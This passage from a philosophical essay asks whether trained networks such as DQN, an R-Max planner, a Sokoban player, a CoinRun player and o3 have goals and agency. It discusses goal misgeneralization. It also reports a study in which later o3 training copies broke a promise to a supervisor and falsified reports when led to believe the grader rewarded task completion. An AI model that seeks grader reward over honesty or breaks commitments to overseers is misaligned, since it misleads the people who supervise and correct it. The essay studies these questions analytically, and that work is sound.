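| A person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No |
| A kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes |
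| A bacterium whose swimming depends on its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The qualification in the last row matters because Barandiaran and colleagues want the whole agent to take part in regulating what it does. They say that a subsystem following a fixed rule, whatever the state of the rest of the agent, acts on the agent like an outside constraint. If a bacterium's sensing circuit steered it towards sugar whether or not the cell could use any, its swimming would resemble a reflex, and they leave open whether reflexes count as agency. This casts some doubt on the bacterium as their standard example of an agent.

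The philosopher Tyler Burge also extends agency to very simple organisms. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, calls behaviour primitive agency when it belongs to the whole organism and comes from its "central behavioral capacities". It is unclear what "central" means. Pollon (2019), in *Agency in the Natural World*, considers whether it could refer to a cell's nucleus or to a central nervous system, neither of which a bacterium has. He concludes that Burge's account is trivial because no evidence could refute it. Without a clear meaning for "central", it is also hard to say whether a network that computes every move of a game player would have primitive agency.

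### The Atari player under the same conditions

It is not obvious whether the individual in DQN's case would be the network's connections, the program that adjusts them, or the computer that runs both. None of these produces or repairs the others, and a saved copy of the connections can sit on a disk for years without decaying. In Barandiaran and colleagues' full definition, an agent is a network of processes that depend on one another, each of which would tend to run down in isolation. DQN's training faintly resembles this, because its moves decide which screens it learns from, and what it learns shapes its later moves. But DQN does nothing to protect its skill at a game, which it loses when it trains on another.

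DQN does better on the asymmetry condition. It cannot start or stop its interaction with the game, because another program feeds it screens and runs it to get moves. But its moves change what can happen next, for instance by taking the player out of an enemy's reach. The condition does not require an agent to always control its interactions, so DQN plausibly meets a weak version of it within the game.

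A network trained to play a game clearly fails the normativity condition, because engineers decided that a higher score is better. If they put a minus sign in front of the reward, the same program would run just as well and learn to score as little as possible. Losing the last life in a game only resembles death, since the network starts the next game with every connection intact. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only optimises a function fixed from outside is not a model of agency.

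They object that DQN's existence does not depend on what it does, not that it is made of the wrong material. They think that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that a set of habits which sustain one another might also form an agent, perhaps in a robot. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from self-maintaining protocells, simple precursors of living cells, to human autonomy.

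### A library that talks

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, apply the three conditions to language models, and a revised version also covers reasoning models. They reject as too liberal the common view that thinking consists of drawing inferences from representations of the world, because not everything a system outputs is an action. They grant that this view makes it easy to call these systems agents, since a model that reads a forecast of rain and recommends an umbrella is drawing such an inference.

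Barandiaran and Almendros find that language models fail the individuality condition. People build and maintain the model, and it is unclear whether "the system" is the text passing through it, the mathematical operations on that text, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it computes. Language models also fail the normativity condition, because the measure of error used in training comes from outside the model. As evidence, they note that a model can often identify mistakes in its earlier answer when asked, but does not do so unprompted.

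"Transforming Agency" considers the asymmetry condition, that an agent must be the source of its interactions with its environment, partly met. A model does nothing until it receives a prompt. But each word it writes becomes part of its next input, and if engineers add memory and tools, it can partly set its own course. The paper argues that training in reasoning gives a model's output the structure of purposeful thought without giving the model any concern for reaching the goal. It concludes that language models are "interlocutor automata", machines that can hold up their side of a conversation, and compares ChatGPT to a library that talks.

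The evidence about mistakes is the weakest part of this case. Barandiaran and Almendros say that reasoning models now often have self-evaluation built in, so a model may catch an error without being asked to check. This doesn't undermine their conclusion, which depends on where the standard for judging errors came from. Rewards and example answers both come from outside the system, so reinforcement learning and imitation training fail for the same reason. If Barandiaran and Almendros are right, Butlin was wrong to give reinforcement learning a special connection to agency.

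### Animals do not choose their rewards either

A defender of trained networks can reply that no animal decided that sugar would taste good. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) note that an engineer supplies an AI system's reward function, while some theories derive an animal's rewards from its body's need to keep quantities such as temperature within safe bounds. They add that these theories still rely on evolution to explain where the bounds came from.

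Chandra Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, makes the point about every reinforcement learner. Learning needs a criterion of success, which the learning itself cannot revise. If cheese brings a learner more reward than grapes, it may choose grapes by accident or through ignorance, but it cannot do so knowingly and competently. A designer could add a second reward function that selects the first, but then the second would be fixed in advance.

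Sripada allows for new attachments, though the basis on which they form remains fixed. For example, a child who innately enjoys company and displays of athletic skill may watch the Detroit Lions, an American football team, with his father and friends until the team itself becomes rewarding. Sripada calls reinforcement learners agents but concludes that they cannot be truly morally responsible for what they do. He treats it as an open empirical question whether humans are such learners.

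This reply answers the complaint that someone else chose the network's reward, but not the complaint that the network has nothing at stake in it. Evolution gave the bacterium its sensors, but the cell itself needs energy to keep from falling apart, whereas DQN does not need points to keep from falling apart.

The goals of living things may also have a different form. Pollon argues that simple organisms tend to move towards the place that best meets several needs, which often compete. Hamidi and Deacon add that many of these needs have lethal limits, so an organism has to stay within those limits rather than simply maximise one total. Suppose that a day of foraging brings an animal 10 units of food and a 2 per cent risk of death, while a day in hiding brings neither. If the animal can accept an average daily risk of at most 1 per cent, it should forage on half of its days. Suppose instead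 that it has no such limit and maximises a single reward, the food minus w for each percentage point of risk. A day of foraging is then worth 10 − 2w and a day in hiding 0, so the animal should forage every day if w is below 5 and never if w is above 5. At exactly 5, every mixture is equally good, so no value of w singles out foraging on half of the days.

This is a limit on what a single reward can express. But engineers can also train systems to maximise one quantity while keeping another within bounds, and reinforcement learning theory has a standard treatment of such problems. So the example is a reason to think a bacterium's goals are more complicated than DQN's, but it does not show that DQN has none.

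### Having a goal without having a stake in it

Suppose two copies of a program are trained to make money by trading. One has to pay for its computer out of its profits, and its owner will delete it if it can't. A company pays all the bills for the other. Both make the same trades, and both find another market when one closes. The first is more like a bacterium because its survival depends on what it does, although it doesn't rebuild its own body as a bacterium does. This gives the first program a stake in succeeding that the second lacks, but it is hard to believe that only the first has the goal of making money.

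Living things also pursue goals that do not keep them alive. Many salmon swim upstream to spawn and then die. A hunger striker may starve for a political cause. Barandiaran and Almendros can explain the hunger striker, because they hold that human norms also come from an identity built out of habits. They want to write a good paper, for instance, because they identify as philosophers, and the hunger striker may be preserving a similar identity. The salmon is harder to explain, because its last journey preserves neither its body nor its habits.

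The best argument for requiring self-maintenance is that without it, any standard of success belongs to an observer. DQN's score is good only because people say so, just as the desk and lamp are a workplace only because people call them one. But Butlin finds another source for the standard in DQN's training. Some outputs became more likely because of the reward that followed them, and this is true whatever anyone thinks of the score. Self-maintenance is one way for a standard to belong to a system, but Barandiaran and colleagues have not shown that it is the only way.

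Self-maintenance is more plausibly a condition for having welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for the system itself. It matters much less to the agency premise. A program without welfare could still pursue a goal that harmed people and work around their attempts to stop it. The biological account could therefore be right about what makes living agents special and still give no reassurance about AI.

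### Agency relative to a frame

Abel and colleagues reject an assumption the argument has made so far, that a system either meets a condition or does not. They start from the conditions in *Defining Agency*, divide normativity into having a goal and adapting to reach it, and argue that each of the resulting four properties depends on a choice that the facts do not settle. They call this set of choices a reference frame.

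They illustrate the boundary with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A stick in a person's hand may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. An engineer has a similar choice with a neural network. The learner could be the whole network, or only its last few layers, with the earlier layers treated as part of the environment. Some quantities that describe the learner, such as its best policy, change with the boundary.

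The same difficulty arises in identifying the source of an action, such as a bird flapping its wings or a wrecking ball knocking down a wall. Abel and colleagues cite a method for finding agents in a diagram of causes and effects, but whether it finds one can depend on which variables the researcher chose to include.

They argue that any behaviour fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal. In reinforcement learning, a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with every policy, because every policy then gets the same total reward. To rule out such empty goals, an observer has to add a principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. Whether a system seems adaptive also depends on what one compares. A finished policy looks adaptive because it gives different outputs for different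 inputs, but it also looks fixed because it always treats the same input in the same way.

Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and they leave open how to choose a frame. They also call the choice arbitrary, but their examples show only that several frames are possible, not that all are equally good. A person's metabolism rebuilds the hand and not the stick, which is a reason to draw the boundary at the skin when the subject is what keeps the person alive. Barandiaran and colleagues' account is more vulnerable on asymmetry, because they admit that the modeller often has to choose whether to describe something as a condition of the interaction or as another variable in it.

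The argument about goals is strongest when behaviour is the only evidence. With DQN there is more evidence, because the engineers wrote the reward function and can inspect how training changed the network. They can also intervene and see how the system responds, just as someone can test a thermostat by opening a window in winter and checking whether the heating turns up. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that, without interventions, behaviour leaves the reward undetermined.

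Frame-dependence makes it pointless to ask whether a network has genuine agency if "genuine" means true under every possible description, because then bacteria and people are not genuine agents either and the word distinguishes nothing. It is more useful to contrast genuine agents with systems that can only be described as if they had goals. A rolling rock can be described as wanting to reach the bottom of the hill, but this predicts nothing that gravity does not already explain. Saying that a system has a goal is informative if it correctly predicts what the system will do when something blocks its usual route.

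Such a prediction still has to specify what it covers, and for a trained network the most important choice is the time period. While DQN is training, a change in how the game awards points will eventually change how DQN plays. Once the engineers stop updating its connections, it will keep playing as before, even if its old moves now lose points. Anyone who says that DQN pursues a high score therefore has to specify whether they mean the system while it is learning or the finished policy.

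## A rat at a lever and a program that plans

Reward can train a rat to press a lever, but as with a trained DQN, that alone doesn't show that the rat acts in order to get the reward. It may press because it expects a food pellet and wants one, or the sight of the lever may simply trigger the movement because pressing led to pellets in the past. Both explanations predict that the rat will keep pressing as long as the food stays good.

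### Making the food unpleasant

In 1981, the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson distinguished between these explanations by giving rats an aversion to the food they had worked for. Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. Later, with no chance to press, they ate pellets and were then injected with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After several pairings, they ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had also eaten pellets and been made ill, but at separate times.

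The rats then returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything. The review *Investigating habits* explains that a reflex-like response should persist when the value of the food changes, while a response that depends on expecting the food should change with it. Withholding the pellets was essential because otherwise the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, which would have weakened even a reflex. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less. Pressing had never brought them a bad pellet, so they must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant.

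Even so, some pressing remained, and Dickinson later wrote that he and Adams had suspected it was habit. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives the two criteria that researchers now use to tell goal-directed action from habit. The animal has to act on knowledge of how the action relates to its consequences, and it has to want the outcome when it chooses. Devaluing the food tests whether the animal's behaviour depends on what it currently wants. To test for knowledge of consequences, experimenters start giving the food whether or not the animal presses. According to *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals*, animals then press less, which suggests that they keep track of what pressing achieves.

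A gentler way to devalue a food is to let the animal eat its fill. In a 2026 experiment, *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice had 45 minutes of free access to a flavoured drink before each test. The drink was the flavour they had earned by pressing on one day and a different flavour on another. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned than after drinking the other. They drank before both tests, so a full stomach does not explain the difference.

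Goal-directed actions can turn into habits with enough repetition, as *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* describes. Dickinson proposed that this happens when an animal no longer experiences a link between how much it presses a lever and how much food it gets. If the lever delivers food only after some time has passed since the last pellet, pressing faster than a fairly low rate brings almost no extra food, so a habit should form after moderate training. If every press has the same chance of delivering food, faster pressing brings more food and the habit should take longer to form. It should still form eventually, because a well-practised rat presses so steadily that it rarely experiences how a change in its pace affects the amount of food. On this hypothesis, reward can teach the same movement either as a goal-directed action or as a habit.

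Habits are harder to demonstrate than goal-directed actions. A rat might keep pressing the lever after devaluation because the procedure failed and it still wants the food. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, point out that researchers have no established positive test for habits. They trained rats to make one response to one signal and a different response to another, with the same food for both. Devaluing the food made no difference, and each signal still produced its own response, as would be expected if the signals controlled the responses.

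### When the payoff disappears

R-Max, a program that the computer scientists Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2002, separately stores the two kinds of information that the rats seem to have combined. One table records which states have followed each action in each state, and another records the rewards. The program uses both tables to calculate what different choices would lead to over several steps, then takes the first step of the best plan.

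The tables start empty. Until R-Max has tried an action often enough, it assumes that the action leads to the highest possible reward, which gives the program its name. Its plans therefore take it towards untried actions, and it replaces these optimistic assumptions with what it observes. In the two-state example, where a short route gives a reward of 1 and a longer route gives 10 after an unrewarded first step, R-Max would try both routes and record the results. With the same discount factor of 0.9, it would value the longer route at 9 and choose it.

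Suppose the payoff of 10 then falls to 0. If someone corrects that one entry in the reward table, R-Max's next search gives 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 for the longer route, so it takes the short one without having to try the longer one again first.

A Q-learner has no such entry to correct, so it has to revise its stored values through experience. These are 9 for taking the longer route and 10 for the action in state 2. With a learning rate of 0.5, they change as follows.

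| Trips since the payoff fell | Value of taking the longer route in state 1 | Value of the action in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 10 |
| 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 2 | 6.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 2.81 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 1.69 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.98 | 0.16 |

The first trip leaves the 9 unchanged because the learner updates it on leaving state 1, when the stored value for state 2 is still 10. The longer route's value takes six trips to fall below the short route's value of 1.

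Unlike the Q-learner, the rats met the spoiled food without pressing for it. To imitate this, engineers could repeatedly place the Q-learner in state 2 until its value there fell to 0. Its value for the longer route would still be 9, because it had not made the move from state 1 in the meantime. Back in state 1, it would take the longer route four more times before it stopped, with the route's value falling to 4.5, 2.25, 1.13 and then 0.56. A rat that learned only in this way would have had no reason to press less in Adams and Dickinson's test.

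The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a section of Sutton and Barto's textbook that compares model-based learning with goal-directed behaviour and model-free learning with habit. The comparison is useful, but a model-free learner can sometimes switch at once too. Suppose a sign in state 1 shows the current payoff, and the learner trains on many episodes in which the sign shows either 0 or 10. It will learn two habits, storing a separate value for the longer route under each sign, and will change its choice as soon as the sign changes. If the sign then shows 5, a table of these values has no entry for it, whereas a planner can use the new number in its calculation. So the devaluation test is good evidence of planning only when training has not already covered the change.

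Planning also depends on an accurate model. In its original form, R-Max is designed for an environment that does not change, and it stops revising an entry in its table once it has enough observations. If nobody corrected the table, R-Max would keep taking the longer route for no reward long after the Q-learner had stopped.

### Having a reason at the time of acting

Butlin counts Q-learners as minimal agents. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, he adds a more demanding form of agency. He argues that systems that use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

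The two-state example makes this plausible. R-Max takes the longer route because it leads to state 2, which gives a reward of 10. Its tables have an entry for each of these facts, and changing either entry can change its choice. The Q-learner takes the same route because it has stored the number 9. Facts about state 2 explain how it came to store that number, but it does not use them when it chooses. One could say that these facts are R-Max's reason for acting, but only part of the history behind the Q-learner's choice.

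This is a reason only in a limited sense. R-Max cannot evaluate whether the reward is worth having, so it lacks what Dung calls intentionality. Butlin counts it as an agent only because it learned its tables instead of receiving them from a programmer.

Other philosophers and scientists make some form of prediction a condition of agency itself. In *Agency as a functional kind*, Davoody Beni identifies agency with the ability to model the outcomes of one's actions, and calls this ability "super-explanatory", meaning that it accounts for the other features agents share. One attraction of this view is that it explains how an agent can fail. A system that represents an outcome can aim at something that never happens, whereas the weather has no intended result. Davoody Beni keeps the definition broad enough to include artificial systems, so R-Max is a good candidate for agency. A rat pressing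 the lever from habit would still be an agent, because it can model outcomes even when it isn't doing so. The simple Q-learner lacks this ability, so it would not be an agent.

Friston and Constant (2026) also require a world model. They hold that an agent's actions rest on beliefs and desires, follow coherently from a model of the world, and have causes traceable to its internal states. A 2023 paper by Friston and colleagues, quoted in the post *Refinement of active inference agency ontology*, distinguishes reactive, sentient and intentional behaviour. It associates model-free learning with the reactive kind, whether the learner uses a table or a deep network. These accounts agree partly because they start from Friston's free energy principle, which describes living systems as acting to reduce the mismatch between their predictions and what they sense. For someone who doubts that principle,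 the accounts are not separate pieces of evidence against Butlin.

Some systems fall between stored habits and explicit search. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, discusses one called projective simulation, a program whose memory is a network of remembered fragments. An input activates one fragment, which activates another at random, with stronger connections more likely to be followed, until the chain reaches an action. Rewards strengthen the connections that led to success. In one game, the program defends a line against an attacker who announces each move with an arrow, and it must learn by trial what the arrows mean. The program's inventors describe the chains as replays of past experience and, in richer versions, of experiences that never happened. Räz holds that the program can be an agent without representing reasons, provided that it has acquired control of its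 behaviour through learning. It is hard to say when such replays would become a model of outcomes.

Ashton and Franklin claim more for model-free learners than Butlin does. In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025), they argue that these learners can have intent, even if they work like "system 1", the fast and automatic side of human thought. They admit that this conflicts with the ordinary idea of intent, which suggests planning and a causal model of the world. They also note that fewer psychologists accept this two-system division than its popularity suggests. Their concern is partly practical. Some harms, such as deception, are defined by intent, so preventing an AI system from deceiving people requires a way to identify intent.

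A person who lies out of habit is still deceiving people, so not planning the lie is a poor excuse. But an AI system that deceives by habit may keep deceiving when deception no longer brings reward, and may fail to deceive in a new situation where deception would bring reward. Calling both habitual and planned deception intentional may be right for assigning blame or writing rules, but it is less helpful for predicting what a system will do.

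The agency premise requires such predictions. Carlsmith's argument about AI risk concerns systems that plan with a model of the world, so the difference between R-Max and a Q-learner matters more for his argument than the difference between DQN and AlexNet.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Engineers gave R-Max its tables and its search, but a network trained without either might still learn to plan. In Sokoban, a puzzle game, a player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Arthur Guez and colleagues found in 2019 that a model-free network called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) played Sokoban very well, and better still when given extra time before its first move. This looked like planning, but a large collection of learned rules of thumb might have produced the same behaviour.

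In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for evidence of planning. By their definition, a planner must form sequences of possible future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let the results influence what it does. This definition does not require a separate model of the environment, so a model-free learner can satisfy it.

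Bush and colleagues trained a DRC network on 250 million steps of play on 8-by-8 boards with four boxes. Each of the network's three layers has 32 numbers for every square, and the network updates these numbers three times before each move. They trained probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, to read two things from the numbers for a single square: the direction, if any, from which the player would next step onto the square, and the direction, if any, in which the player would next push a box off it. Both depend on moves that the player has not yet made.

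The probes predicted these future events far better than similar probes given only the board. This comparison matters because a probe can sometimes compute an answer that the network has not represented. Each probe here had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to solve Sokoban on its own.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Several routes grew at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some examples, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra updates, the probes predicted its later moves more accurately.

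The arrows might still have been a by-product that played no part in choosing moves, so Bush and colleagues changed them. For each possible answer, a probe has learned a list of 32 numbers, w, that marks that answer in the network's activity. If g is the activity for one square, the intervention is

new g = g + w

The researchers built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short or a long path. The player normally took the short one. They added the pattern for "never" to squares on the short path, and the pattern for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long path. In another 200 levels, they did the same with a short and a long route for a box. They counted a level as a success only if the network solved it by the longer route. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with patterns from untrained probes.

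| Layer changed | Player takes the long path: trained probe | Player takes the long path: untrained probe | Box takes the long route: trained probe | Box takes the long route: untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The untrained patterns also sometimes worked, though their success varied widely from one random pattern to another. The trained patterns did much better, especially in the third layer. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, adding "never" to the short path also changed the rest of the decoded plan to follow the new route, including on squares they had not edited. This suggests that adding "never" does more than draw a wall across the short path, as a sceptic might propose.

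The plans also emerged in training alongside the network's ability to benefit from extra time to compute. Bush and colleagues saved a copy of the network every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The better the probes could read plans from a copy, the more additional puzzles that copy solved when given extra time.

There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. There is less evidence that it evaluates them, mainly examples in which it replaces a bad route with a better one. The network's design may have helped it learn to plan, since it stores information square by square and updates it several times per move, which suits route-finding. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a network of a different design and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether an ordinary network in an ordinary environment would learn to plan.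 They also did not train the same network to imitate an expert's Sokoban moves. It might have learned to plan that way too, so their result does not show that reinforcement learning makes planning more likely than imitation training.

DRC does show that "model-free" describes how engineers trained a network and is a poor guide to what the network learned. The label "model-based" can also mislead, because some methods use a model only during training and produce a system that acts without looking ahead. Alex Turner was therefore right to recommend finding out how a policy works before calling it an agent. If forward search is what enables a system to act for reasons, DRC has a good claim to doing so, although nobody built search into it. It would be a mistake to class every deep network trained without a model as reactive.

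DRC can change its plans when walls appear or disappear in the middle of a level, so it is flexible about how to get boxes onto targets. But unlike Adams and Dickinson's rats, it would not respond to a change in the payoff once training had stopped, and neither would DQN. The trained DRC network receives only the board as input, so it would go on planning routes for the boxes as skilfully as before.

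## The game agent that ran past the coin

The trained Sokoban player had one plausible goal, to get boxes onto targets. A player trained on another game, CoinRun, also seems to pursue a goal, but that goal is harder to identify.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, describes the task as "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Only the coin brings a reward. In the original game the coin is always at the end of the level, so a player that heads for either the coin or the end reaches both.

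### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on 100,000 game levels for 200 million steps. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, which was always beside the right-hand wall. They then separated the coin from the wall by testing the network on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The experiment is old and its network is small compared with current ones, but researchers still cite it as a standard example.

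This is called goal misgeneralization. A system in new conditions keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what earned the reward. In a capability failure, by contrast, the system stops doing anything sensible.

The player did collect many coins. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment to promote a method developed by their company, Aligned AI. Their ordinary player got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50 per cent, so most of the coins the player collected may just have been on its path. In one level, the trained player passes the coin and then jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely. Langosco and colleagues, who scored their player differently, found that it missed the coin somewhat less often than a player that could not see coins would.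 The coin may therefore have weakly influenced the player's behaviour.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the player became much more likely to go for the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate study, repeated the experiment and found that a player trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level learned to collect them anywhere.

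A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose that one player always seeks the coin and another always runs to the end, and that neither ever dies. When the coin is in a random place, the second player hits it by accident half the time. If a fraction p of the training levels have random coins, the average rewards are

coin-seeker: 10

end-seeker: 10(1 − p) + 5p = 10 − 5p

At p = 0, both players earn 10, so the reward doesn't favour either behaviour. Which one the network learns then depends on which is easier to learn. At p = 0.02, the end-seeker earns 9.9, so the coin-seeker has a small but consistent advantage.

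### Reward, the coin or the end of the level

On Butlin's account, the player's goals depend on its training history. Training preserved the connections that moved the character right because those moves led to reward, so on his view the goal of the whole system is to get reward over an episode. Getting the coin is a goal in turn, because the game's code rewards touching it. If the coin had been elsewhere, the reward would have been there too, and reaching the end of the level was never rewarded in itself. By this standard, the player makes a mistake whenever it runs past the coin.

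If the agent's goal is instead defined by its present behaviour, the goal is to reach the end of the level, because the agent goes there when it could have collected the coin. The agent therefore succeeds when it reaches the end, even without the coin.

The network's reward estimates complicate this second answer. The network has two outputs, an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates how much reward is still to come. Training uses the critic's estimates to adjust the actor. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and the coin made no discernible difference.

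They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, so if the actor had had the same target as the critic, the character would have stopped there or come back. Instead, it kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The actor had learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to assign a high value to the wall. Since only the actor chooses moves, "move right" best describes what the finished policy does.

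Reward itself is a poor candidate under this second approach because the policy, like the Sokoban player's, never receives it as an input. The policy can respond only to things on the screen that used to accompany reward.

The player's training history gives us a standard for judging it, but can be a poor guide to what it will do. Anyone using that history to predict the test would have expected the player to go for the coin. This limits what Butlin's account can contribute to the agency premise, because a system could have reward as its goal in his sense and still do something else once conditions changed. The test result also counts against Dung's suggestion that the reward function seems to determine a model's final goal.

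In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the player needed keys to open chests, and only opening a chest brought a reward. The researchers trained it in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. It kept collecting keys it couldn't use because collecting them had led to rewards in training, whereas the usual argument about AI risk is that a system will gather resources because they serve its final goal.

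### The frog and the fly

Philosophers have long disagreed about a similar question with frogs. A frog shoots out its tongue at small, dark, moving things. Where frogs live, these are mostly flies, but a frog will also snap at a pellet flicked past it. Some state of its visual system triggers the snap, and it is unclear whether that state represents a fly, food or just a small, dark, moving thing.

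Butlin notes that several theories of representation, including those of Ruth Millikan and David Papineau, derive standards of correctness from a history of selection or learning. On one such view, the frog's state represents food because the mechanism survived by feeding frogs, so a frog that swallows a pellet has made an error. On a view based on what the frog can tell apart, the state represents a small, dark, moving thing, and the frog has made no error about what is in front of it.

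This case closely parallels CoinRun. Food corresponds to the coin, and the small, dark, moving thing corresponds to the rightward direction, the cue the system actually follows. In both cases, an experimenter separates two things that used to go together. Despite the pellet, most people would still conclude that the frog is trying to catch something, but that its way of catching food works only in a normal pond.

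CoinRun is easier to investigate in one respect, because engineers can retrain the player with the coin somewhere else and see how the result changes, whereas nobody can rerun the evolution of frogs.

### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

Alex Turner has argued since 2022 that reward changes a policy during training, but that the policy need not come to seek reward. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies "agents"*, he recommends the word "reinforcement" over "reward", which sounds pleasant and suggests that the policy will pursue it. His argument is mainly about model-free methods that directly strengthen whichever outputs led to reward.

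Suppose a person presses a button whenever a cleaning robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever processing led the robot to do so. That processing might recognise rubbish and guide the robot's arm, but it doesn't have to represent the button. If the robot later learns what the button does, it doesn't automatically have a reason to press it. If its goal is to clear up rubbish, it has a reason not to, because pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of cleaning.

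One objection is that training selects policies that get a lot of reward, so it should favour policies that seek reward. Turner replies that training just as strongly favours seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the place that brings reward is the only red object, training selects equally for reaching red objects. CoinRun fits this argument well. Turner also points to evolution, which selected for leaving offspring but did not produce people who care only about that.

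Turner's argument does not cover every kind of reinforcement learning. A commenter on his post *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* pointed out that some methods maximise reward directly, such as AIXI, an idealised agent that no computer could run, and the tree search in programs like AlphaGo, which looks ahead for moves that lead to high reward. Turner agrees about AIXI in theory. R-Max, the program that plans with stored tables, is a simpler case. Reward is a goal for such a system in the ordinary sense that changing the reward it expects changes what it chooses.

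Language models raise another difficulty because, while the robot starts training with no concept of a reward button, a base model has already been trained on a lot of text about how people train and test AI systems. It may therefore produce reasoning about its grader, the program that scores its answers, before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen that reasoning. Turner acknowledged in 2025 that he had not understood this when he first made the argument. Training on a variety of tasks may also encourage reward-seeking, because working out what earns a high score helps with almost every task, unlike a trick for solving mazes.

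Whether this happens is an empirical question, and Turner's own definition suggests a test. When a system can either get the reward or complete the task, but not both, it optimises reward if it reliably chooses the reward.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from Apollo Research and OpenAI ran a test of this kind on language models. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. They therefore changed that belief and observed whether the behaviour changed.

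Telling a model what the grader prefers does not work well, because the model may recognise a test. In one example, a model's answer looked loyal to users, but the model said it should follow their preference because graders would reward that. Højmark and colleagues instead trained models to predict the text of thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, that described the grader's preferences as fact.

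There was a further problem. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain style of code might infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. The researchers therefore made two copies of each model. In one, the documents said that the grader preferred a style f and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. In the other copy, the preferences were reversed. If R₁ and R₂ are the rates at which the two copies use f, the measure is

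gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means the model tends to side with the grader. The styles differed only in trivial ways, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither made the code better.

They applied this to four saved copies of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from successive stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew during training, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Gaps within pairs that did not include the grader changed little. The growth was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the evidence was mixed on the other two.

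Another experiment used a choice that matters more. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could then complete its programming task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set said that the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted tasks completed.

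| Copy of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

On the same scale as before, the gap is about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one. This means that documents saying the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early in training and multiplied them by about 68 late in training. The gap was also much larger for the late copy in a second test, which involved falsifying reports.

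This is much better evidence of reward as a goal than CoinRun provides. The invented documents described what each party wanted but never showed a model acting on it, so the late copy could not have been imitating an example. It combined new information about the grader with a task it already faced, much as Adams and Dickinson's rats combined their new knowledge that pellets were unpleasant with what they already knew about the lever.

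The evidence about training over time comes from only one run, and most of the tasks were short. The documents also did more than change one belief. Both sets made the early copy break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. Finally, the test cannot show whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to its connections.

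### Cheating in training

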